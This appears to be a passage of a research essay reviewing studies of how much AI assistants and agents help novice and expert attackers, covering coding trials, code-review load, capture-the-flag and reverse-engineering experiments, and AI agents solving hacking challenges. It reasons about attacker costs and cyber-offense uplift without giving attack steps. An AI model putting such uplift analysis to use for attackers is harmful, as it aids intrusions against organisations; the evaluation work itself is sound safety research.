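The cost model assumes that users leave working code alone. An experiment on writing suggests that people working outside their field may change it. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked employees of a British financial firm to plan and write articles for its website, a job its web analysts normally do. They randomly assigned who could use the firm's AI tool.

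*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) lists 78 participants: 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers. With AI, all three groups planned articles about equally well. Graders scored the finished articles out of 5. The analysts averaged 3.96 and the marketing specialists 3.92, but the technology specialists averaged only 3.42.

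*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) explains this result with interviews, which showed that the technology specialists often made the model's drafts worse. They removed marketing language because they preferred plain writing, cut articles below the length that search engines favour, and deleted the lines that invite readers to act. One data scientist admitted he hadn't fully understood what the AI was doing and had "added random stuff". The technology specialists had the same tool as the marketing specialists but couldn't tell which parts of its output were good.

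The cost model can include this mistake. Let *f* be the chance that a user breaks a part that already works. The chance of ending up with a working part is then

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

If the novice in the earlier example breaks one working part in ten, the chance that each part ends up working falls from 80% to 74%, and his chance of finishing a five-part project falls from 33% to 22%. Code gives him some protection that prose doesn't, because a crash warns him of a bad change and he can undo it. He gets no such warning if he deletes a safeguard whose purpose he doesn't understand.

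AI was still of some use to the technology specialists, despite their low scores. Participants took 22 minutes on average to write with AI and 87 without it, and an attacker can do harm without matching a specialist's quality. The more relevant finding for attackers is that it mattered how far the task was from a person's own field. A network administrator who turns to crime is in roughly the same position as the marketing specialists, while a fraudster who has never programmed is further from programming than the technology specialists were from marketing.

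### Confidence in insecure code

The oldest of these experiments, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), dealt directly with faults that programmers miss. Its 47 participants, most of them students, worked on security-related programming tasks. All could use the web, and 33 also had an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI.

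On four of the five tasks analysed, a smaller share of the AI group wrote secure code. The fifth task, in the programming language C, gave mixed results. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that an earlier experiment using only C found just 10% more security bugs with AI. Across all the tasks, the difference between the AI and control groups fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Yet on every task, the AI users were on average more confident than the control group that their answers were secure.

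One participant, for example, had to write a function that signs messages so that recipients can tell who sent them. The assistant's code stopped with an error. The participant worked out from the error message what was missing, wrote some tests, saw the code pass them and submitted it. The code worked but wasn't secure. The participant had checked carefully for a beginner, but the tests covered only whether the function did its job, so they missed the fault.

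Among the AI users, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones. On some tasks, people without security experience also copied more of its suggestions (22%, compared with 9% for people with experience, on an encryption task), but on others there was little difference. Of the secure answers, 87% had needed significant editing. Codex is long obsolete, and current models should make fewer security mistakes. But users may still be overconfident, since they have even less reason to doubt code that is usually right.

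### What carries over to attackers

METR's first result is the easiest to misapply. AI slowed those developers because they had a fast alternative that a novice lacks, which was to write the code themselves. Suppose that a task takes an expert two hours by hand and 143 minutes with AI, and that a novice using AI needs three times as long as the expert using AI, or about seven hours. The novice still saves time if he would have needed more than seven hours by hand. If he could never have done it by hand, he gains a working tool for seven hours' work, even though an expert would have been faster without AI. The slowdown is more relevant to skilled attackers who maintain their own tools, and METR's later data suggest that even they may now save time.

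The developers also did work that an attacker can skip. Their projects had strict standards, and other contributors reviewed their changes. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right, but left out documentation and tests or broke formatting rules. A criminal who needs a crude tool to work for a week can ignore these shortcomings. He still has to catch any wrong assumption about the victim's system, and he is less able to do so than the developers, who had five years' knowledge of the code around their changes.

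Many of the security flaws in Perry and colleagues' experiment would do an attacker little harm, since nobody is likely to attack his tool. But some flaws would hurt him, such as weak encryption in a tool that locks a company's files for ransom. The tool would appear to work, but the company may be able to recover its files without paying. An attacker would need some knowledge of encryption to foresee this, and the participants who knew least about security were the most inclined to copy the AI's encryption code.

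The gap between perceived and measured speed could affect how many people attempt attacks. Someone who overestimates how much AI can help him may start an attack he would otherwise have thought beyond him. But he should learn from experience faster than METR's developers did, at least about whether an attack worked, since an extortionist knows if he has been paid. The developers couldn't know how long a task would have taken without AI.

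None of the coding experiments described here included people who couldn't program at all. Perry and colleagues screened out anyone who couldn't read a simple loop, and Shen and Tamkin required more than a year of Python. Even if AI narrows the performance gap among people who can program, it won't necessarily help those who can't. Shen and Tamkin mention a study of small-business owners in Kenya in which AI advice improved results for the stronger businesses and worsened them for the weaker ones.

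## Who pays for code review

Those trials mostly measured how programmers checked code they had generated themselves. At work, a colleague usually checks it as well. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, which shows the proposed changes line by line. In *code review*, one or more reviewers read the request, comment on it and ask for corrections, and then somebody accepts ("merges") or rejects it. The process catches faults and spreads knowledge of the program through the team.

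When AI speeds up writing code, review can become the bottleneck. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every programmer on a team spends six hours a day writing one change and one hour reviewing a colleague's. If a model cuts the writing to one hour and reviewing takes as long as before, each programmer can complete three and a half changes in a seven-hour day. Writing is now six times as fast, but output is only 3.5 times as high, and review takes up half the day instead of a seventh. Even if writing took no time, each programmer could complete at most seven changes a day.

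According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security slowed her team down, while writing code rarely did any more.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Reviewers may start to skim, whereas the invented example assumes that they keep reading as carefully as before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year, with unlimited access to AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

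Each active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The researchers credit AI with only part of this increase. In their main estimate, it raised a developer's output by 46%. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review. The share of pull requests that received a review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

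Yet developers undid merged changes no more often than before. The AI reviewers may have caught enough faults, or much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary. The extra faults may also have been too subtle for anyone to trace to a change and undo it within a few months.

Studies of open-source projects have less consistent findings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in AI research projects wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. But Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged pull requests written by agents that had received no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to close to 14% by early 2026, the same as for human work. They also warn that such trends can reverse with a reasonable change of definition,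 such as whether the person who launched the agent counts as a reviewer.

Reviewers report more strain. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those asked to compare the present with the time before AI, 60% said they saw oversized pull requests more often and 13% less often. For subtly wrong code, the figures were 40% and 26%, and for reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted, 47% and 19%. Developers who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up, although most thought it made their reviews better and faster. This may be because the busiest reviewers were the first to use it.

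Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, tested the effect of AI reviewers more directly. GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025, and the people who maintain projects there adopted it at different times. Across 3,937 projects, they compared changes in the workload of 689 maintainers who adopted it with changes among those who had not yet done so. After adoption, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. Some of the extra comments may come from the tool itself, but maintainers still have to read them.

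People submitted more at first, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, but later submitted less than the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts kept rising, and those that the AI tool reviewed took longer to merge. Most of these accounts were older bots that follow fixed rules, so the study is evidence about what happens when a project adds an AI reviewer, but only weak evidence about AI-written code. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected more work.

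The testing company CircleCI has data on how much new code reaches the finished product. Programmers usually develop a change on a "feature branch", a separate copy of the program, and then merge it into the main branch, which is used to build the product. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analyses 28 million automated runs that built or tested code in September 2025. The median team had 15% more runs on feature branches than a year earlier and 7% fewer on the main branch. Teams at the 90th percentile had 49% more on feature branches and only 1% more on main. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) gives a median rise of 7.7% on feature branches and no change on main.

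Teams therefore seem to start more work without finishing more. Bowley objects in *More code, less delivery* that an automated run is neither a release nor a finished feature. The data also don't show which code came from a model. CircleCI sells products meant to remove the bottleneck it describes.

### Contributions that nobody checked

Code review relies on an informal bargain in which authors make their changes easy to assess and reviewers give their time in return. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries what happens to that bargain when an AI writes the code. Most didn't reject such code on principle, but they wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Rahman and colleagues call missing rationale, validation and ownership "reviewability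 debt", because the reviewer has to do the work that the author left out. Even correct code can have this debt, since a reviewer who gets no explanation must still check that the code is correct.

Newman and colleagues found the same problem inside a company. Of the respondents, 49% said code authors were unable to explain or justify their own changes more often than before AI, and 26% said this happened less often.

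In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular open-source projects for the worst cases, pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, with 42% coming from just two projects. The monthly count was at most five until mid-2025 and had reached 342 by May 2026. Maintainers merged 0.6% of these pull requests and closed the typical rejected one within about six hours, often without giving a reason. The true number must be higher, because many projects don't use such labels.

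Maintainers applied the label to code they already thought was bad, so the 0.6% doesn't measure how often a beginner's generated code works. The stated reasons are more informative. In 42 cases the program would not build with the change, which the contributor could have discovered by trying it. In 64 the change didn't fix the intended problem, and in 67 the contributor had supplied too little evidence of testing. Many of these contributors had apparently skipped even the checks that take little skill and left them to the maintainer.

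In January 2026 cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying people who report security flaws in it. Xu and colleagues write that a surge of low-quality AI-generated reports had taken up much of the maintainers' time and produced few useful findings. The senders risked very little by being wrong, but an attacker who tried to exploit one of these imaginary flaws would have wasted his own time.

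### Who reads generated code

Developers also accept faulty code when they will have to deal with the bugs themselves. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly professional developers, and observed another 14 building a small web application with their own AI tools. Only 25.0% of the respondents said they read every line of generated code thoroughly before running it. Another 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one respondent (99.1%) had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

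Respondents who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs. The correlation was −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But respondents rated both their reading and their bugs themselves, at a single point in time. Conscientious people may read more and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons, and people who never look closely may not know how many bugs they have accepted.

About one in ten respondents with up to seven years of programming experience read every line thoroughly, and those with five years were no more likely to do so than beginners. Among respondents with eight years or more, about half did.

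But in the observed sessions, seniority didn't predict who understood the finished code. The researchers asked each participant to explain, fix or change part of the application. Those who had written the important parts by hand, or had deliberately read them, went straight to the right file, while some of the others couldn't find it. Two developers who had typed almost nothing were just as quick, because their teams had given the agent written rules that made it lay out code in a familiar way.

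The two findings are compatible. Experience may make people more inclined to check, but understanding a particular program comes from writing it, reading it or already knowing its structure. A low-skill attacker could in principle understand a short generated tool by studying it for an evening, but he is less likely than a veteran to try and has no familiar layout to rely on. The sessions can't show how far a complete beginner would get, because even the juniors had some training or had built real projects.

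### How an attacker's costs differ

None of these studies included attackers, so any comparison with them has to rest on reasoning about how their work differs.

The contributors in Raskin and colleagues' study could leave broken code for a maintainer to deal with, whereas an attacker, as in the cost model, has to deal with it himself. He would therefore probably be less careless than the slop figures suggest. But he may still be unable to check the code well, even with a reason to do so. The Bangladeshi developers had to maintain the code they accepted, and nearly all of them still missed subtle bugs.

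The attacker also has nobody else to review his code. This spares him the delays that companies face, since he doesn't have to wait for approval or review colleagues' code in return. The review load doubled at the company in He and colleagues' study because hundreds of people were submitting code to the same queue, a problem he doesn't have when working alone. But he also has no second reader to catch mistakes. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but would have spoiled how people saw their email in almost every other case. The team had reviewers who knew the product, but it noticed the problem only after merging the change.

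An attacker can pay to have AI agents review the code. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran reviewing and repairing agents on 465 pull requests and measured how much text the models processed, which is what AI companies charge for. For changes of the same size, each extra point on a ten-point scale of code quality went with a bill 3.5% to 6.1% lower, or roughly 22% to 35% lower for typical good code than for typical bad code. Messy code therefore costs more to check, but not prohibitively more. It matters more to a low-skill attacker that he can buy a review he lacks the skill to do himself. The study measured the price of the reviews, not whether they would catch the faults that matter to him.

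How much review code needs depends heavily on how long it must last. Much of a reviewer's effort protects people who will have to read and change the program years later. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers cited a failed build or an incorrect fix 106 times, but cited breaches of the project's AI policy or contribution guidelines 229 times. They rejected other changes as duplicates, pointless, or too large to read. An attacker with a throwaway tool can ignore most of these objections, so the costs that companies report are much higher than his. Those costs are a better guide for a criminal group that maintains its tools for years, or for an attack that must stay hidden and so must meet the cost model's higher quality bar.

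Developers must also fit new code into existing code. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in projects begun since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the gap. Another reason, according to Newman and colleagues' interviewees, is that models miss the unwritten conventions of large, old programs. Developers in METR's first trial also reported that models miss these conventions. An attacker who builds a small tool from scratch avoids this problem, so the gain from AI should be closer to that in the newer projects.

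That holds only while the tool stays on his own computer. The victim's network is also a large, old system full of unwritten conventions, and the attacker usually can't read its code or ask the people who run it. The developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* had faults that didn't show up in a working demonstration, such as two halves of an application that had come to use different formats for the data they exchanged, or a fix that silently switched off a safety check. They could find these later by reading the code or testing it further. A tool built on a wrong assumption about the victim's system can pass every test the attacker is able to run.

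CircleCI's figures suggest how much developers depend on having somewhere to test. In its second-quarter data, the median team made 3.9 runs on feature branches for every run on the main branch, and 23% of the main-branch runs still failed. Some of those failures probably had nothing to do with the new code. These teams owned the whole system, had written tests for it and could see the error messages. In the earlier report, they typically repaired a broken main branch in about an hour. But an attacker may not get a realistic test until he uses the tool on the victim. If it fails, he may see no error message, and the attempt may have alerted the defenders.

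When the target is unfamiliar, an attacker has more to do than review the code, and the extra work should be harder for a novice than for an expert. A skilled attacker can guess what the victim is likely to be running, build a copy to practise on, or ask an experienced partner what a failure means. A low-skill attacker working alone can ask a model, but he has to know which details of the failure to report, and the model has only the information about the network that he can give it.

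## Security trials with chat assistants

Some researchers have given people security tasks and a chat assistant, and recorded how far they got. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial at Meta, which develops the Llama models. It compared 31 security experts with 31 technical people from outside security. Participants attempted hacking exercises first with a search engine and then with Llama 3 405B as well. The model didn't significantly raise their success rates, though the non-experts benefited slightly. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice could have raised the second-stage results, or tiredness could have lowered them. Individual results also varied so much that the trial could have detected only a large effect.

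### Complete attack chains

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND avoided the problem of order because the researchers assigned AI access at random. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the trial to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. According to Sperisen and colleagues, who later worked with the same challenges, participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours.

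The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete operation, so the trial could measure completion of whole chains as well as progress on single steps.

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Aguirre and colleagues describe their estimates of completion uplift as generally insignificant and treat the larger figure for novices as limited evidence of skill levelling.

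A statistically insignificant result can mean that AI had no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one. If half of the 157 participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them. Chance could then shift the difference between the groups by about 20 points either way, so an observed gain of 18 points would be compatible with no true gain or with one of almost 40. The trial would have needed more than 100 novices in each group to reliably detect a true gain of 18 points. The 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

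The results therefore don't establish the first of the four claims, that checking cancels novices' uplift. On the easiest chain, the best estimate is a sizeable gain. On the harder chains, novices gained little or nothing, but that could be because the models never produced a solution that anyone could have made to work. The trial also can't show how much more the novices would have gained if somebody else had checked and repaired the code, so it gives no direct estimate for the second claim, that checking reduces uplift without cancelling it.

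Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going, and did not help equally with every task. The burden of checking could produce the same pattern. Early in an exercise, novices need general explanations and simple commands whose results they can see. Later steps depend more on the particular system and on whether they understood the earlier results correctly. But later steps may also be harder for the model, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether the novices' limits or the model's caused it.

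### Why finishers' times can mislead

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison would be biased even in a much larger trial. Random assignment makes the full groups alike, but if AI affects who finishes, those who finish with AI will differ in skill from those who finish without it.

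Two hypothetical cases show that the bias can be in either direction. Each compares 100 novices without AI to 100 with AI, with an eight-hour limit.

In the first case, 10 skilled novices finish without AI, taking 4 hours on average. With AI, 10 equally skilled novices finish in 2 hours, and 18 others, who would have failed without it, finish in 7 hours. AI has helped all 28, but the average finishing time has risen from 4 hours to about 5.2.

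In the second case, 10 quick novices each finish in 3 hours without AI, and 10 slow ones each take 7. With AI, the quick ones still take 3 hours, but the slow ones rely on faulty code and run out of time. The average time among those who finish falls from 5 hours to 3, although AI has helped nobody.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **First case: number who finish** | 10 | 28 |
| Average time of finishers | 4.0 hours | 5.2 hours |
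| Average time if non-finishers count as 8 hours | 7.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| **Second case: number who finish** | 20 | 10 |
| Average time of finishers | 5.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Average time if non-finishers count as 8 hours | 7.4 hours | 7.5 hours |

Counting everyone gives the right answer in both cases. Researchers could also compare the share of each group that has finished after each hour.

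In the RAND trial, more novices seem to have finished the easiest chain with AI than without it, which resembles the first case. If so, the 2.2 figure may understate how much time AI saved them. Comparing it with the technical participants' 1.4 is still risky, since a different share of each skill group may have finished.

The same bias can affect later steps in a chain. If AI helps weak novices past the first step but they then fail at the second, the success rate among people who reach the second step would fall, even if AI had made nobody worse at it.

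### Reading a program without running it

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied reverse engineering, a task in which mistakes are much harder to see. It involves working out what a finished program does without its source code. Defenders use it to understand malicious software, and attackers use it to look for weaknesses.

The study had 48 participants, half of whom described themselves as novices and half as experts. The novices had two years' experience on average and the experts six, so even the novices knew far more than a complete beginner. Each participant worked on two programs, one with AI and one without, and the researchers chose at random which was which. The participants spent 109 hours in total. The AI tools ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. The tools could summarise a function (a block of code that does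 one job), suggest names for it, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions in a chat.

Participants could read the programs but not run them. They wrote an explanation of how someone could get the flag instead of recovering it themselves, and two researchers marked each explanation out of 8. Participants therefore lacked the usual advantage of a CTF, where they can use a flag or error message to check whether they are right. The researchers then divided each score by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate".

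With AI, the novices' rate rose from about 0.04 points a minute to 0.07, an increase of roughly 98%, and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. The experts' rate rose only marginally, and that change could have been due to chance. This is the clearest support for skill levelling among the chat-assistant studies, and evidence against the claim that checking cancels novices' uplift. The novices gained even though they couldn't test anything the model told them.

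However, the understanding rate overstates how capable the novices were. Someone who scores 3 points in 70 minutes has a rate of 0.043 points per minute. Scoring the same 3 points in 40 minutes raises the rate to 0.075, but he understands no more of the program. Across all sessions, with and without AI, novices averaged 3.1 points out of 8 and experts 4.8. An attacker who needs to understand every part of a flaw benefits little from reaching a partial understanding sooner. The lack of a significant difference between 24 novices and 24 experts also does not establish that they performed equally well.

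The model was best at recognising standard algorithms, which programmers have documented publicly. It correctly named 85% of the functions that used them, compared with 66% for people. It correctly named 57% of the other functions and people named 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts with AI spent much less time on four functions that used standard algorithms, but much more on two that were specific to the program. They seem to have moved their effort to harder parts of the work without finishing any sooner.

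### Names, notes and invented flaws

Compiling source code into a finished program usually removes function names, comments and other clues, and analysts try to recreate these "artifacts" as they read. With AI, the average number of artifacts per program rose from 41 to 67 for novices and from 54 to 84 for experts. People who added more artifacts by hand tended to understand the program better, but artifacts that the model wrote directly into the program had no clear relationship with understanding.

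Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name is a way of understanding code, since the analyst has to commit to a view of what it does. People did better when they read the model's summary of a function and then renamed the function themselves. This is only a correlation, and better analysts may be more likely to do both. Still, it shows why counting the model's output is a poor way to measure uplift, since a novice could fill a program with plausible labels in minutes without knowing which were wrong.

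The model's made-up answers did the most visible harm when people asked it to find vulnerabilities. Three participants reported a memory flaw that didn't exist, each in a different function, because the model had suggested it. They spent at least 231% more time on those functions than the average participant. Participants spent about five minutes on a typical function, so an increase of that size would add about 12 minutes to a session that usually lasted a little over an hour. Outside the study, an attacker could lose days trying to exploit a flaw that doesn't exist.

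Such cases were rare, though. Of the 96 written explanations, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, and half of these came from sessions with AI, so AI didn't make people wrong more often overall. It sometimes replaced an ordinary misreading with a detailed false claim, which took longer to investigate. The study probably exaggerates this part of the burden, because participants weren't allowed to run the program, which would have made the claim easier to test. On the other hand, they only had to explain an attack and didn't have to debug one or adapt it to a real target.

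Understanding rates varied widely among the AI users. In Basque and colleagues' comparison, the top ten averaged 0.17 points a minute and the bottom ten averaged 0.02. Nine of the bottom ten were novices, but so were five of the top ten. Both groups asked the model a similar number of questions in total, but the weaker users asked twice as many about each function (3.4 compared with 1.7). They also relied on the model more for long functions, where its answers were worse. Of the 11 people who usually asked all their questions the first time they looked at a function, nine were in the top ten.

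Repeated questions may have been a sign of confusion as much as a cause of it, since someone who understands the first answer has no reason to ask again. The number of novices at the bottom doesn't establish the third claim, that checking burdens novices more than experts, because novices would probably fill the bottom places without AI too. The study does show that many people can gain little even when the group gains on average. A trial of novices like those in the top ten would give very different results from one of novices like those at the bottom.

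### A live competition

Tang and colleagues studied a CTF in which participants could run code and see whether it worked. Researchers from IBM and the College of William & Mary held the 24-hour competition on campus, with 17 new challenges that no model could have seen in training. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study, of whom 17 had never played in a CTF and 22 rated their knowledge of the subject as low. They could use a chat assistant that ran Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 people.

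The study can't measure uplift because every participant could use AI. Its value is its record of what they did with the model's answers.

Most participants said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command or piece of code before running it, but they typically ran whatever the assistant suggested. The median time between a suggestion and the participant's next message, which reported the result, was 23 seconds. Participants almost never rejected a suggestion after reading it, and those with more expertise behaved similarly. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and described the participants as little more than a link between the model and the computer.

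This may be a sensible way to play a CTF, where a failed command does no harm and finding the flag confirms success. As in the cost model, the habit becomes riskier when a failure may alert defenders.

Many participants got stuck when the first answers didn't work. On hard challenges, people with little CTF knowledge often gave the model too little information at the start and then kept refining an approach that could never succeed, which Tang and colleagues call a "rabbit hole". The better players told the model what they suspected, which approaches looked promising and what the error messages said. One strong team mentioned that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which the model couldn't have found out otherwise. Players needed knowledge to see which details mattered for this kind of debugging.

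Some of the weakest players kept pasting in the whole challenge and asking for a solution, which the researchers compare to playing a slot machine. They usually did this in the same conversation, so each new answer could repeat the last one's mistakes. In the cost model's terms, their attempts were not independent. Tang and colleagues report a 13% success rate for this approach, compared with 27% for novices' tasks overall. But their appendix defines the 13% as the share that failed, so the figure is unreliable.

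Counting only tasks with a known outcome, people with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. Among participants who knew little about CTFs, 91% of those with a lot of AI experience solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those with little. But the researchers measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had already solved with AI. Someone who has solved more than five is likely to be good at solving challenges, even if they report knowing little about the subject, so these results don't show that skill with AI can replace knowledge of security. In the reverse-engineering study, which measured how often people had used AI for such work, experience made no clear difference to performance.

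A few beginners learned quickly. One participant, who reported no experience in any CTF subject, asked the assistant to explain unfamiliar ideas and then used what they had learned to set it new tasks. They solved several challenges and came second among players with no experience. Their main difficulty was not knowing what to ask. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers learned less when they had AI, but they could get a complete solution without asking for an explanation. On these harder challenges, the model often failed to provide a complete solution.

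The competition supports part of the third claim. Beginners had more trouble than experienced players recovering from faulty answers, at least on difficult challenges. The competition doesn't show how large the difference was, because Tang and colleagues did not measure how much of each person's failure came from checking the answer and how much came from the request that produced it.

### The same models working alone

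The researchers also tested four agent programs on the challenges, running each with the same three Claude models available to the participants and allowing up to three attempts at each challenge. The best agent, a company's own product running Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second in the competition. Its attempts took about four hours in total and cost about $96 in model fees.

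This comparison is better evidence of the burden on users than the human players' scores alone. If participants had failed only because the models weren't good enough, an agent using the same models should have failed too. The agent succeeded on many challenges because it could choose its next step, run its own code and read the results. A beginner who copied commands back and forth more skilfully might have done much of this too.

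But the gap between agents and novices doesn't measure the verification burden alone, because the agent also wrote its own prompts, worked without getting tired, and had tools that the chat assistant lacked. The design of those tools mattered a great deal. Another agent program using the same Sonnet 4.5 model solved only 3 of the 17 challenges. The model also mattered, since no agent solved more than three with the older Haiku 3.5.

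The best agent failed five challenges, which its developers then retried with a person watching. They solved two more, enough to put the agent first overall with 5,700 points. In one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to start a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to read the program's code instead, supplied a file it had been unable to download, and later suggested that it inspect more of the code.

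The person did very little work, but needed judgement to recognise that the agent was trying to fix the wrong problem. An agent can therefore take over most of the debugging and still leave the user with the part that a novice finds hardest. This suggests that if the burden lasts as models improve, as the fourth claim holds, it may consist of a few difficult decisions rather than hours of routine repair. A single competition can't show whether later agents will make those decisions too.

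### Refusals, weak prompts, low motivation and model limits

Novices can fail for reasons unrelated to checking code, such as the model refusing to help. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people, or about one in five of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages. The delays may have limited their progress, especially if they came at an important step, but most participants had few refusals or none.

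A refusal is easy to notice, so unlike a silent failure, it wastes time without misleading the user about whether the code works. Weak results caused by refusals show that a safeguard had an effect, but would understate what the same person could do with a model that refused less. In the CTF, 91% of refusals and similar errors occurred in conversations with people who had little AI experience. Tang and colleagues think many of these came from how people asked, because the agents didn't have the same problem on the same challenges.

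Refusals also probably don't explain every weak result among novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used models without safety classifiers, which are separate filters for dangerous requests, yet *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists no significant uplift on the trial's main measure.

Poor prompting is harder to separate from checking. A user who leaves out half the problem in his first message has failed at prompting, and the model may give a bad answer that checking could not fix. But if the answer doesn't work and he can't tell the model what went wrong, he has failed at debugging, even though he debugs by writing prompts. Much of the difficulty that Tang and colleagues describe as missing context is of this second kind. Teaching users to write a better first request would help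 with the first problem but do little for the second.

Motivation could bias the results in either direction. Participants received $10 for joining the 24-hour CTF study and $50 for completing the reverse-engineering study. A criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars may keep going after these participants would have stopped. He may also use AI because he doesn't want to put in that much effort. If part of the onboarding uplift in the RAND trial came from motivation, AI may help people by making them less likely to give up, even when it doesn't make them better at checking. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

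The most important alternative explanation for the failures on RAND's harder chains is that the models weren't capable enough. On those chains, there may have been no gross uplift for checking to reduce. When Sperisen and colleagues tried the same challenges with agents and newer models, the agents solved all of them, but this doesn't show whether the earlier chatbots could have done so with a better user.

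To find out what held a novice back, a researcher could give the novice's unfinished conversation to an expert. If the expert can turn the model's answers into a working solution, the novice was held back by checking, repair or integration. If not, the problem was the model or what the novice asked it. A larger trial could give some novices AI alone and others AI plus an expert who only checks and repairs the output. The difference in completion rates would measure the verification burden. RAND varied only whether people had AI, and the reverse-engineering study also lacked an expert helper, so neither measured this difference.

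### When experienced people gain more

Both the RAND trial and the reverse-engineering study point towards larger gains for novices, though only the second found a significant gain. Some evidence from people who use agents points the other way. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Experienced teams were considerably more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The agents weren't assigned at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in many ways.

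*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of practised users, also found large gains. It recruited 40 penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report weaknesses. The researchers paired people of similar experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to use an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to test the same practice network. Those with the agent made 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without AI. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent reached the internal part of the network, as did three of the 20 without AI.

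Experts in the reverse-engineering study gained almost nothing, while these testers gained a lot. This may be because a chat assistant mainly provides knowledge, which experts already have, whereas an agent also does a lot of work they would otherwise do by hand. If so, skill levelling may be more typical of chat assistants than of AI in general. However, the study of these testers used different tasks and much newer models, so the comparison can't establish the reason.

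The testers' extra output still needed checking. Expert judges rejected 25.5% of the findings reported by people with the agent, because the evidence didn't support them or because they repeated other findings in a different form. The average numbers of valid findings imply a rejection rate of about 19% without AI. The rate was only moderately higher with the agent, but the number of rejected findings rose from 27 to 105. An organisation that pays for such a test has to examine all of them. An attacker can ignore most of them once he has found a way in, although he may waste time on some first.

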